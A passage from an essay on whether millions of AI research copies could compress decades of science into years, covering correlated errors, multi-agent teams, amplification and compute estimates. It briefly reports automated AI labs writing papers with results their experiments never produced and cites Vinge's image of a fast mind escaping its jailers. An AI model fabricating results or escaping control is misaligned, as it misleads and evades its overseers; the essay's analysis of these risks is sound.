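Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured r on Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, such as the number of piano tuners in Chicago. Fifteen openly available models gave 2.5 million answers to 529 such questions. Across the questions, the correlation between the errors of two answers was 0.906 when they came from the same model and 0.591 when they came from different models.

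| Correlation of errors | Effective number of 30 | Effective number of a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 0.591 (different models) | 1.65 | 1.69 |
| 0.906 (same model) | 1.10 | 1.10 |

Averaging 30 answers from one model reduced the error by a median of 1.7 percent. It would have reduced it by 74 to 79 percent if the model had no consistent bias on each question. Averaging removes the random variation between answers, but it can't remove the error that the model repeats in every answer to the same question.

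Letting the copies debate did not help either. After three rounds, the spread of their answers had shrunk by 93 percent, but their shared error had barely changed. A lab that took agreement among the copies as a sign that they were right would have grown more confident for no good reason.

Fortuna and Bertalanič tested small models, with at most 72 billion parameters and with extended reasoning switched off. The best got the order of magnitude right on only about a third of the questions. Larger models surely make fewer errors, but their remaining errors may be no more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared different models on multiple-choice questions. When two of the 71 models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had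 chosen at random among the three wrong answers. Some of the excess may come from the questions, since some wrong answers tempt people too. But two models had more errors in common if the same company had built them, and more accurate models had more errors in common even when different companies had built them.

For research, a lack of variety in ideas may matter more than shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett, who found that different language models' responses to creative tasks resemble each other much more than different people's do. Repeated answers from a single model have the same problem. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) observes that regenerating a response ten times yields ten different texts that often cluster around one idea. Each text is drawn separately, so nothing steers it away from ideas in the earlier ones.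 The paper's remedy is to draw many candidates and keep a set of good ones that differ from each other. On open-ended writing, this gave a better combination of quality and variety, but it is also a form of selection, which the proposal to run more copies was meant to avoid.

Trammell argues that even if every copy of a model were as clever as Einstein, a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

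### When a team of agents beats one

Many studies have reported that several AI agents working together do better than one, but the comparison is often unfair because the team uses more computation. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined 123 comparisons from nine studies in which a team had beaten a single agent that answered only once. In 53 of them, the team's advantage disappeared when the single agent could answer several times and take the most common answer.

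One of the nine studies illustrates the problem. Over 14 pairings of a model with a benchmark, a single answer was right 67.0 percent of the time on average, and five agents that debated were right 71.5 percent of the time. A simple vote over the five agents' first answers, before any debate, was right 74.7 percent of the time, so the gain over a single answer did not require debate. Voting helped much more here than averaging did on the Fermi questions, presumably because more of the mistakes were random slips that the other agents could outvote.

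Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also gives a mathematical reason why discussion often adds so little. If all the agents have seen the same evidence, their messages can't contain any information about the answer beyond what that evidence contains. Discussion can still help them think longer, but a single agent can do that by itself. Discussion can add information when agents hold different evidence. Suppose three agents each have one random bit, and the question is whether the number of ones is odd. Any one or two of them can only guess, but all three together know the answer. Researchers who run different experiments are in a similar position.

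*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared a single agent with a team that used the same amount of reasoning. On questions that require linking several facts, the single agent did at least as well. The paper's theory predicts that teams become competitive when a single agent can no longer make good use of all the information in its context, as might happen in a long research project.

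*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest controlled comparison of single agents and teams. It covers four kinds of team and six sets of practical tasks, in 260 configurations with the same tools and instructions and about the same total computing. On financial analysis, a team with a central coordinator, whose members could look into different sources at the same time, scored 63.1 percent, compared with 34.9 percent for one agent, a relative improvement of 80.8 percent. On planning tasks in the video game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than one agent, by 39 to 70 percent.

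An example shows why. To make a wall in the game, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the object. A team assigned one member to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, but only the third member's work was necessary, because the lookup was instant and everyone could already see the inventory. Kim, Gu and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent could complete more than about 45 percent of the tasks alone.

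These results come from 2025 models, and today's agents complete far more tasks alone. The statistical model behind the 45 percent figure explains only a little over a third of the variation in performance. Because total computing was fixed, each member of a team had less of it than a single agent did. The proposal would instead increase the total so that each copy runs at full strength, and a team that did worse than a single agent under a fixed total might then do better. The contrast between finance and Minecraft should hold up better than the exact numbers, because it depends on whether a task can be divided.

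### Three laboratories and one

None of these tasks is research in the usual sense. Schmidgall and Moor (2025), in *AgentRxiv*, came closer by giving automated AI laboratories a research problem and a shared archive where they could post papers and read one another's. The laboratories had to find better ways of prompting a small model, GPT-4o mini, to solve 500 mathematics problems. One laboratory, writing 40 papers in sequence, raised the model's score from 70.2 to 78.2 percent. Three laboratories working in parallel wrote 120 papers and reached 79.8 percent, at three times the cost.

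The parallel laboratories were much quicker at first, reaching 76.2 percent after seven papers, while the single laboratory needed 23. If seven is the count for each laboratory, the three had written about 21 papers in total, so they did roughly the same work in a third of the time. By the end, they had written three times as many papers as the single laboratory but were only 1.6 percentage points ahead.

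That gap is eight of the 500 problems, which could be luck. The comparison also favors the parallel laboratories, because the best of 120 attempts on one test will usually beat the best of 40 even if the attempts are no better on average. The slowdown doesn't show that parallel work became inefficient, since improvements get harder to find as the score rises, for one laboratory as well as three. Three laboratories are also too few to estimate an exponent. Trammell suggests separating the effect of parallel work from the growing difficulty of improvements by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem for the same length of time.

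Sharing results mattered a good deal. When Schmidgall and Moor stopped a laboratory from reading its own earlier papers, it got stuck at about 73.8 percent. Even with the shared archive, the laboratories sometimes duplicated each other's work, because nobody assigned them different projects and each could see a result only after another had finished it. Some papers reported results that the experiments had never produced, which Schmidgall and Moor suspect happened partly because the system kept whichever draft an AI reviewer scored highest. They had to check the code and results by hand.

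### Dividing labor instead of averaging guesses

The formula for the effective number applies to averaging guesses at the same question, so a value close to 1 does not mean that a million copies are worth only one researcher. If 30 copies each test a different compound or prove a different lemma, the lab gets 30 results, and it hardly matters that the copies think alike, as long as each can do its own task. In the example of the field with 100 projects, identical copies could cover every project if somebody assigned each copy a different one. Most of the work in a large research program consists of separate tasks like these, which is the best reason to expect a lot from additional copies.

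Correlated errors also limit how well copies can check one another. Suppose one step in 100 contains an error. A reviewer who misses a tenth of the errors leaves one bad step in 1,000, while a copy that misses nine-tenths of them, because it would have made the same errors itself, leaves nine. Proof-checking software can check mathematics instead, and laboratory experiments can expose mistakes that every copy shares. Where neither is available, extra reviewers of the same kind add little and will not stop a dangerous mistake that they all share.

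Developers can try to make the copies differ, but the easy ways of doing so have had little effect so far. When Fortuna and Bertalanič made the models' answers more random, a team's error changed by about 1 percent at most. Giving each agent different instructions seemed to help, but they could not distinguish the effect from chance after correcting for the number of tests they ran. Teams of five different models with similar accuracy had 6.6 percent less error than teams made of copies of one of those models, though no mixture beat the most accurate model.

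Choosing models for their differences works somewhat better than mixing them at random. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected 38 models' answers to everyday prompts and measured how differently each pair writes by how poorly their answers compress together. The groups of five they chose for these differences gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally able groups. This gain is useful but far smaller than five independent thinkers would offer.

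Trammell expects training to do more to vary the copies, because developers can alter a neural network much more freely than anyone can alter a brain. A group of AI researchers might eventually be more varied than a human group of the same size. The training would have to avoid making the copies less like human researchers, since the proposal's safety depends on that likeness.

Variety matters most in deciding what to work on, because someone has to draw up the list of tasks before the copies can divide it. In human science, the list comes from thousands of people who disagree about which problems are important and which approaches are hopeless. If one copy writes the list for a million others, it will contain only projects the model would generate, and asking 30 more copies for suggestions will mostly produce the same projects.

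## Whether many ordinary thinkers can replace a better one

If no copy could ever have a certain idea, the group will not have it either, however well the copies divide the work. Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993) raises a version of this problem by imagining a dog's mind run at very high speed and asking, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" Vinge uses the example to distinguish "weak superhumanity", which Bostrom later called speed superintelligence, from "strong superhumanity", which is close to Bostrom's quality superintelligence, a mind that is better and not just faster.

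A thousand years of dog living would presumably not add up to any human insight. But a dog cannot write down what it has learned or teach it to the next dog, so its last century starts from about where its first one did. People can do both, and over the past thousand years they produced calculus, vaccines and computers with much the same brains as they had in the eleventh century. Vinge also mentions that a mind of fixed capacity would come to resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years. Writing helps with this limit too, because a lab could stop a stale instance and start a fresh one that reads the old one's notes.

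The dog example shows that some thoughts can be beyond a mind's reach no matter how long it has. Some may be beyond humans too, but the argument's first premise requires only progress that human minds would eventually make. It is harder to say whether average minds would make that progress. A field's progress over several decades includes the work of its few best people, who would be missing from a million copies of an average researcher.

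Vinge thought that even weak superhumanity could be dangerous. He argued that a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the jailers would surely find a way out after a few years of thought, or a couple of minutes of the jailers' time.

### Agents that live for one day

Yudkowsky posed a harder version of the dog problem in 2018, in a critique of a proposal by Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI. Christiano wanted to train an AI to imitate a person working for a short time, then have many copies of it work together on questions too hard for one copy. A new AI would learn to imitate the whole group, and the process would repeat. Christiano calls the step from one imitator to a more capable group "amplification".

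In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Yudkowsky imagines agents that each run for at most one day. They start out knowing only arithmetic but are bright enough to understand algebra by the evening. He asks how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that takes account of how the slope of the error changes without calculating the Hessian, the enormous table of second derivatives that describes those changes in full.

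Yudkowsky chose Hessian-free optimization as his example because no everyday metaphor explains it well enough to be useful. A teacher can compare a second derivative to acceleration, but someone who knows no calculus could not use the method in a design, let alone invent it. An agent that gets only as far as algebra by the end of the day never reaches calculus, and its successor starts again from arithmetic.

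The agents could get around this by following instructions for running a program they don't understand and letting the program invent the method. Yudkowsky rules this out because each agent would then be like an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine, a simple device that can run any computer program given enough time.

Machinery of this kind is surprisingly easy to build. *Progress update* (2018), from Ought, a nonprofit that studied how to break thinking into small pieces, describes a system that answers questions by splitting them into smaller ones and reusing earlier human answers. The engineer Derek Elkins worked through two tiny expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal notation in which one can write any program. The system could then evaluate every other expression without human help. Simple agents can therefore carry out any computation, but somebody still has to supply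 the program. If the case for safety is that the agents are human-like, it would not cover a program they execute without understanding it. Yudkowsky argues more generally that a system made of safe parts can still be unsafe.

Christiano called this a disagreement about "the decomposability of cognitive work", meaning whether hard thinking breaks into small pieces that separate agents can do. He conceded that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as necessary, but expected that even people who each had little time would eventually reach good enough answers. He proposed finding simple tasks on which the two of them had different intuitions and running the experiment.

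A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay defended decomposition by arguing that people can divide anything they can write down formally, including calculus. In the commenter's view, one agent can hold one part of a theory while another holds the next, and intuition only reaches the same conclusions faster.

The same commenter thought two other cases were harder. One is a skill that someone has learned by practice and can't put into words, which a group would have to relearn from scratch. The other is a flash of insight. A group can replace this with a brute-force search through possible solutions, but the search is a form of strong selection and may turn up a solution that fools whoever checks it.

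### What happened when people tried it

*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes an experiment with 103 programmers. Each programmer worked on a problem for ten minutes, then handed the notes and code to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles, and each would have taken one of these programmers 20 to 90 minutes alone. The group started 40 problems and solved four.

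The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on one problem. They made substantial progress but never got the answer, probably because of a single wrong line of code. The program had become so large that nobody could understand it and find the mistake in a ten-minute turn. One participant recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading it. Turns went better when an earlier player had left a self-contained job. On one problem, the next step was to write a fast test for whether a number is prime, which a player could do in ten minutes without understanding the rest.

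The experiment barely tested what large numbers of people can do, though its results look bad for decomposition. The players spent 48 hours on 40 problems, or 72 minutes per problem on average, about as long as one person might have needed. Goldhaber and Evans also note that they made no rigorous comparison with solo work and that players might have improved with practice. According to Ought, some players could not have solved these problems alone either.

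In Ought's other experiment, Mosaic, participants split a question into a tree of smaller questions, and each person worked on one part at a time. Seven to ten people from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organizations met for seven one-hour sessions, mostly to answer reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way. Ought hesitated to draw conclusions but said decomposition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

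Ought later had people judge arguments one step at a time. They caught some invalid arguments but disagreed so often about individual steps that the method was unreliable even for arguments with one to five steps.

One supporter of the idea, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, thought there was a good chance that people could learn to break a task like inventing Hessian-free optimization into tiny pieces. If so, the commenter expected good demonstrations within a year or two. Two years later, someone asked about the demonstrations. They had not appeared, and the commenter admitted that progress had been much slower than hoped.

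Results with language models were somewhat encouraging. In EleutherAI's *Factored Cognition*, a research group split toy arithmetic tasks into steps and got GPT-3, a model from 2020, to do tasks that it otherwise failed. But people have known for centuries how to split arithmetic into steps. Much of the work of inventing something is figuring out what the steps are, and none of these experiments tested whether a group of short-lived agents could do that.

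### Short lives and long ones

The one-day limit came from Christiano's training method, which needed many examples of people doing whole tasks. As Yudkowsky understood it, the method could not get enough examples if each person worked for a month. Yudkowsky also understood the first agents to be less able than an average person, and doubted that people with an IQ of 90 who lived for one day would ever invent fire or the wheel. Yudkowsky was much more positive about able researchers with long lives, writing that "a civilization of Pauls could do nice things".

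A limited lifespan matters because newcomers have to catch up before they can contribute. The table gives the share of a career left after catching up, assuming 8 working hours in a day, 40 in a week and 80,000 in a career.

| Time needed to catch up | Ten-minute turn | One day | One week | One career |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 20% | 98% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 6 hours | none | 25% | 85% | over 99% |
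| 10,000 hours (about five years) | none | none | none | 88% |

Where the table entry is "none", more workers of the same kind do not help, because each runs out of time before starting. Better notes might help. A commenter on the relay experiment suggested telling one player in every few to only organize the information for the next players, and in at least one problem the players had come up with this themselves.

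A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay thought it plausible that 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, could match one scientist working for a year. That would take about 1,900 times as much labor. But the commenter did not believe that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week, unless they acted as "human transistors" and carried out steps they did not understand. Another commenter worried that even a week might not be enough, since a scientist could spend all of it trying to understand what the others had done.

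Running fast copies of human-level researchers is much closer to a civilization of Pauls than to the relay experiment. Each copy can work for as long as the task requires and starts with everything the model learned in training, so it only has to catch up on what the others have found since. The copies still have a milder form of the relay players' problem, because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. On a long project, a copy has to rely on notes, as those players did, and a mistake in the notes can go uncorrected for a long time.

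Yudkowsky's challenge is therefore a strong objection to using short-lived, below-average agents, but it gives little reason to doubt long-lived, able ones. However, Yudkowsky thought that imitating an able person exactly would be harder than building something that outperforms that person.

### An exchange rate between quality and numbers

Able researchers still differ a good deal from one another, and a large group of good ones might not match a few great ones. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought who models how quickly AI could speed up its own development, compares quality with numbers by estimating how much a small improvement in researchers' ability raises their output today, then asking how many extra researchers would have the same effect. Perhaps making every researcher one standard deviation more productive has the same effect as tripling their number, and either change makes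 progress 1.5 times faster. Davidson then assumes that each further standard deviation has the same effect.

These figures are only illustrative, but they show how quickly the numbers grow.

| Standard deviations above average | Equivalent increase in number of researchers | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 times | 1.5 times |
| 2 | 9 times | 2.3 times |
| 4 | 81 times | 5.1 times |
| 6 | 729 times | 11 times |
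| 12 | about 530,000 times | 130 times |

They correspond to a parallelization exponent of about 0.37, near the severe end of the range that people assume for large research staffs.

Davidson accepts that perhaps no number of average people could ever match the speed-up from a supreme genius, and doesn't claim that the table shows 729 average researchers can replace one who is six standard deviations better. In Davidson's model, most of the growth comes from AI systems getting better, and extra researchers serve mainly as a unit for measuring that improvement. The model treats each tripling of researchers as equally useful however many there are already, which Davidson considers very unrealistic for actual copies but reasonable if the "copies" stand for better minds. The method can therefore estimate how many extra researchers a better model is worth, but at high levels it doesn't support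 using ordinary copies in place of a better model.

The chain may also break because quality becomes more valuable as it rises. A mind better than every mind before it may find many ideas that nobody has found yet, because they are easy for it and nearly impossible for everyone else. Davidson thinks this is a fair point and suggests checking whether, among human researchers, the gap between the tenth-best and the very best is larger than the gaps lower down. That check is limited by how few people are at the top. If talent follows a bell curve, only about eight people alive are more than six standard deviations above average, and nobody is at the level in the last row of the table.

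Estimates of how much quality is worth are uncertain even near the human range. Davidson's preferred parameters imply that ten times as much effective training compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) makes researchers progress 4 times faster. A separate calculation, based partly on a survey of researchers at AI labs, gave 2.2 times. If the lower figure is right, quality is less valuable and ordinary copies are a better substitute for it.

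### Kasparov against the World

A chess game from 1999 is the most famous attempt to replace one great thinker with many lesser ones, and it gives evidence for both sides of the question. Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, played over the internet against anyone who wanted to join. Each side had a day per move, and his opponents played whichever move got the most votes. Four coaches, the oldest of them 19, recommended moves to the voters. About 50,000 people voted at least once, and more than 5,000 voted on a typical move. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves.

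Kasparov beat 5,000 people playing together as the World, which suggests that the abilities of many people don't simply add up. But in *Kasparov versus the World*, the physicist Michael Nielsen argues that the game shows how well people can combine their abilities. Kasparov said it took more energy than any other game in his career, and he often could not tell who was winning. The World had no player as strong as Kasparov and had to discuss its plans on a public forum that he read.

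Nielsen gives much of the credit to Irina Krush, one of the coaches, who was 15. Krush collected ideas from the forum and from stronger players, and published a tree of possible moves with the best replies to each. The tree kept people from wasting time on moves that others had already refuted. From move 10 to move 50, the World always played Krush's recommendation.

The crowd's importance is less clear. Marko, the forum's volunteer editor, and Haworth report in *The Kasparov-World Match* (1999) that 90 to 95 percent of voters saw only the coaches' suggestions, and that 10 to 20 regular analysts formed the core of the forum. A strong player who commented on Nielsen's essay believed that Krush and one Russian grandmaster did most of the work, and would have bet on three ordinary grandmasters against Kasparov if both sides had a day per move.

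This commenter also found that extra time narrows differences in skill. The commenter could beat opponents rated 1,000 points lower while blindfolded at a normal pace, but found them much harder to beat by correspondence, where they could consult opening books and move the pieces around instead of picturing them. If the same is true of research, a fast but ordinary thinker could make up for part of a gap in talent, though Kasparov still won when both sides had extra time.

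The World lost partly because its best analysis did not always decide its moves. At move 51, an inferior pawn move narrowly won the vote, and some people claimed to have stuffed the ballot. At move 52, the voters rejected the move that Krush and most of the forum preferred. Later analysis suggests the World could still have drawn until a mistake at move 54. At move 58, an email failure delayed Kasparov's move to Krush, so her reply never appeared on the site. The voters chose a move that the forum's analysts knew would lose quickly.

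Voting, like averaging, removes random mistakes much better than shared ones. In a chess position with 30 possible moves, if half the voters choose blindly and the rest split evenly between two sensible moves, each sensible move gets more than a quarter of the votes and each of the others gets less than 2 percent. A shared mistake nearly won a vote in 2025, when 143,000 players with five coaches drew a game against Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that on the fifth move, 35 percent voted for a move that would have given away a piece, and that this move lost by only 700 votes.

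The size of the crowd alone has not decided these games. An earlier World team lost badly to Anatoly Karpov. Paul reports in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player* that about 70,000 people lost to the former champion Viswanathan Anand in 2024, and that a Norwegian crowd lost to Carlsen in 2014. A crowd drew with Carlsen in 2002, when he was 11.

A team of AI copies would avoid many of the World's problems. Every member could be as good as Krush, all of them could keep up with the analysis, and nobody could stuff the ballot. But 5,000 copies of Krush would be tempted by the same bad moves and would have no stronger players to consult. They would do best where patient checking can replace insight. It often can in chess, because following a bad line far enough usually shows that it loses. In mathematics, a failed proof gives a similarly clear answer. In much of science,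 though, a bad idea can look promising for years, and recognizing it early is part of what distinguishes a great researcher from a competent one.

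## How many decades of research could be compressed into a few years

Even if ordinary copies can't replace the best researchers, millions of them working fast might still make decades of progress in a few years. Estimates of how fast research would go range from 1.5 to more than 30 times today's pace. Forecasters disagree about how much experiments would slow the copies down, and they imagine very different AI systems, some much better than any human researcher.

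### How many copies a lab could run

To train a language model, a company runs it on an enormous body of text. The model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word), and a training program adjusts its weights. Training takes only about three times as much computing per token as ordinary use, so a company that can train a model already has the chips to run a great many copies of it.

The forum post *How large of an army could you make* gives a formula for this:

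years of work per day = X / (Y × Z)

One post estimated that in 2050 the training chips alone could run about a million copies of the AI at 100 times human speed. Together the copies would do about 274,000 years of work per day, compared with 547 for the assumed 200,000 people working on AI capabilities. The estimate is based on the computing used in training, the number of days the training took, and the computing one copy needs to do a year of work. It could be wrong by a factor of a thousand in either direction, mainly because nobody knows how much computing a copy needs.

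The formula gives only the total amount of work, which a lab can divide between copies and speed. The chips that run a million copies at 100 times human speed could instead run 100 million at human speed. Trading copies for speed has a limit, because a model writes one token at a time and its chips need time to move data for each one. But a model can read a whole text at once. Lukas Finnveden points out in *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* that an AI could therefore split into ten copies, follow ten lines of thought, and then read all ten results almost immediately.

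Finnveden also estimated how many copies the world could run, using figures from 2023. Suppose a developer trains a model for a year on a quarter of the world's AI chips, with the usual 20 tokens of text per parameter. The model would have about 11 trillion parameters, and the same chips could then run it at 23 million tokens per second. That is enough for 23 million copies at one token per second each, or about 500,000 at 50 tokens per second. The chips needed to train a larger model in a year could run more copies of it, because training compute grows with the square of a model's size while the compute needed to run it grows only in proportion.

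In October 2025, *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, by Epoch AI, a group that researches trends in AI, estimated that OpenAI was producing about 19 trillion tokens per day, or 220 million per second. That is nearly ten times as many as Finnveden had expected from a quarter of the world's chips, mainly because OpenAI's model, GPT-5, was far smaller than the one Finnveden imagined. GPT-5 used perhaps 50 to 300 billion parameters for each token.

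How many workers this represents depends on how many tokens a person's working day is worth.

| Basis for comparison | Equivalent number of workers |
|---|---|
| Speed of human thought (240,000 tokens in a working day) | 80 million |
| Tokens GPT-5 needed for software tasks (800,000 to 8 million for a day's work) | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Estimated computing power of the human brain | about 100,000 |

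Epoch AI combined the first two methods into an estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 400,000 to 300 million. Seven million workers at human speed do as much total work as 140,000 at 50 times human speed. The comparison applies only to tasks that GPT-5 could do, which did not include running a research program.

The number has probably grown a lot since. According to Epoch AI's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold per year since 2023. Epoch AI also reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's spending on computing was tripling every year. If OpenAI had used both gains entirely to run more copies of GPT-5, it could have run nearly 40 times as many after a year, or about 270 million workers. In practice, much of the gain goes into training and running better models.

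*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates more cautiously that if a model could do AI research as well as a top expert and cost about as much to run as today's models, a single leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. A shortage of copies is therefore unlikely to limit the proposal.

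The copies would also need computing power for their experiments, and a chip can't run a copy and an experiment at the same time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats computing power for running models, for experiments and for training as three separate possible bottlenecks, with human labor as a fourth.

### Amodei's compressed century

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei predicts that powerful AI will give biology and medicine 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He imagines millions of instances of one model, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He bases that speed on the models of the time, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20 seconds.

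Amodei bases the forecast on his view that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. Examples include genome sequencing and the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He guesses that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often. One reason is that the same few people tend to make them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or lengthy experiments. Some discoveries also come long after they become possible. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes. Most of these discoveries also don't depend on one another, so different teams could pursue them at the same time.

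Amodei lists five factors that limit what intelligence can do:

- **Speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals and hardware take time, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Need for data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data from accelerators to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** In a chaotic system, even an enormously better predictor sees only slightly further ahead.
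- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, clinical trial rules and people's habits slow the use of new technology.
- **Physical laws.** No amount of thought gets a signal past the speed of light.

Amodei expects AI to find ways around some of these limits, for instance by inventing laboratory methods that replace animal experiments. He is therefore open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very skeptical of 100 years in one. A thousand years in ten and a hundred in one are the same hundredfold pace, but a series of experiments that each depend on the last takes a minimum amount of time. Many such series can run in parallel in either case, while ten years leave room for more of them to run one after another.

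Clinical trials seem like an obstacle, given how long the osteoporosis trials described earlier take. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. The first mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months. This argument is good for diseases where a cure shows quickly, but it helps less with osteoporosis because better drugs do not shorten those trials.

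However, Amodei's forecast does not directly support the argument's first premise, because each instance is supposed to be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he goes further and imagines a country of 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel laureate. He also argues that the same few people tend to make the major discoveries, which counts against relying on copies of average ability. But the facts needed for CRISPR were in the literature for decades, and a large group with time to read everything might have connected them sooner without being any cleverer.

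### A century of technology in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, make a similar forecast for technology as a whole, and derive it from a model of economic growth. In the model, the growth rate of technology is proportional to

S^0.75 / A^2.4

where S is total research effort and A is the level of technology already reached. The 0.75 is a parallelization exponent, and the 2.4 reflects how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. Making progress ten times faster takes about 21.5 times as much research effort, because 21.5 to the power of 0.75 is 10. To keep up that pace while ideas get harder to find, research effort then has to grow by 40 percent per year, or about 29-fold over a decade. Multiplying the two gives roughly 600 times today's effort by the end of the decade.

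MacAskill and Moorhouse start counting once AI systems contribute as much to research as all human researchers together. In their conservative case, AI research effort then grows 5-fold per year, because each year algorithms improve 2.5-fold and the computing available to run them doubles. Over ten years, research effort grows ten-million-fold, which in their model produces more than 300 years of progress at the present rate. In their aggressive case, AI systems also speed up their own improvement, so research effort grows 25-fold per year and a hundred-trillion-fold over the same ten years.

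The conclusion doesn't depend on the exponent being 0.75. If it were 0.4, the required effort would be about 9,000 times today's, and if it were 0.3, about 62,000 times, both far below ten million.

But the conclusion depends on how progress scales with research effort. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse credit Trammell with an alternative model in which progress rises with the logarithm of effort, because additional researchers increasingly have to wait for experiments that can't run in parallel. Each tenfold increase in researchers then adds a little under twice today's rate of progress. Ten million times the effort makes progress only 13 times faster, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. A century of progress in a decade requires a tenfold speedup, so this leaves almost no margin, and MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the case for it is no longer clear under this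 model. The model seems the more relevant one for the proposal, which relies on enormous numbers of copies.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that physical experiments would not hold progress back too much. Theoretical fields and those that can use simulations could advance enough to raise the average rate of progress even if particle physics and medicine made no progress. Researchers could also spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the most informative experiments, and society would have strong reasons to build more laboratories and automate them. To be cautious, they raise the required growth in effort another tenfold, to about 10,000 times.

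The first reason changes what the forecast means, because a century of progress confined to mathematics and software would differ from the century from 1925 to 2025, which produced penicillin and jet aircraft as well as the theory of computation. The tenfold allowance also depends on whether thinking can make up for missing experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume in their calculation that it always can to some extent, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 1. If the elasticity is close to zero, as in the second of Whitfill and Wu's models of AI research, no amount of extra thinking can make up for the missing experiments.

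The growth figures are compatible with instances of ordinary human ability. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure effort in equivalent human researchers, and their baseline assumes that developers use every gain to run more copies at the same level of ability. They think this understates the growth, because developers could run smarter models instead. They also expect AI researchers to surpass the best humans, and some of their replies to objections about experiments rely on this expectation.

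### SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp

Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to compare three imaginary AI companies instead of using growth models. NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. SlowCorp has a week to do its research and a smaller staff, while AutomatedCorp has 50 years and a much larger staff. All three get the same total computing power for their experiments, measured in H100s, a type of Nvidia chip.

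| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Today's median at a leading AI company | Today's mix, after rapid hiring | World's 100 best |
| Number of H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| H100-years in total | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

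AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent one calendar year in which 200,000 AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people. That speed includes a factor of three for working around the clock and some allowance for better coordination, so each instance thinks less than 17 times as fast as a person. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that a fifth of an H100 can run one researcher at human speed. A company that used 2 million of its 10 million H100s for this could run 10 million researchers at human speed, or 200,000 at 50 times human speed.

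Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. Since the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, they argue that AutomatedCorp should progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp. Their best guess is about 20 times.

AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times as much labor as NormalCorp but gains only a factor of 20, partly because Greenblatt and Lifland assume an exponent of 0.3 for large staffs. Under that exponent, 50 times as many researchers do only 3.2 times as much, which combined with the 50-fold speed makes about 160 times as much effective labor. The rest of the gap comes from the fixed supply of computing power. AutomatedCorp's staff can plan each experiment far more carefully, but they can't run more computation than NormalCorp's. A commenter thought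 a factor of 10 more likely than 20, because a thousand research groups working separately might find the same 20 insights 50 times over. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that developers have already solved the problem of copies thinking too much alike, which remains unsolved in today's models.

### Is the comparison symmetrical?

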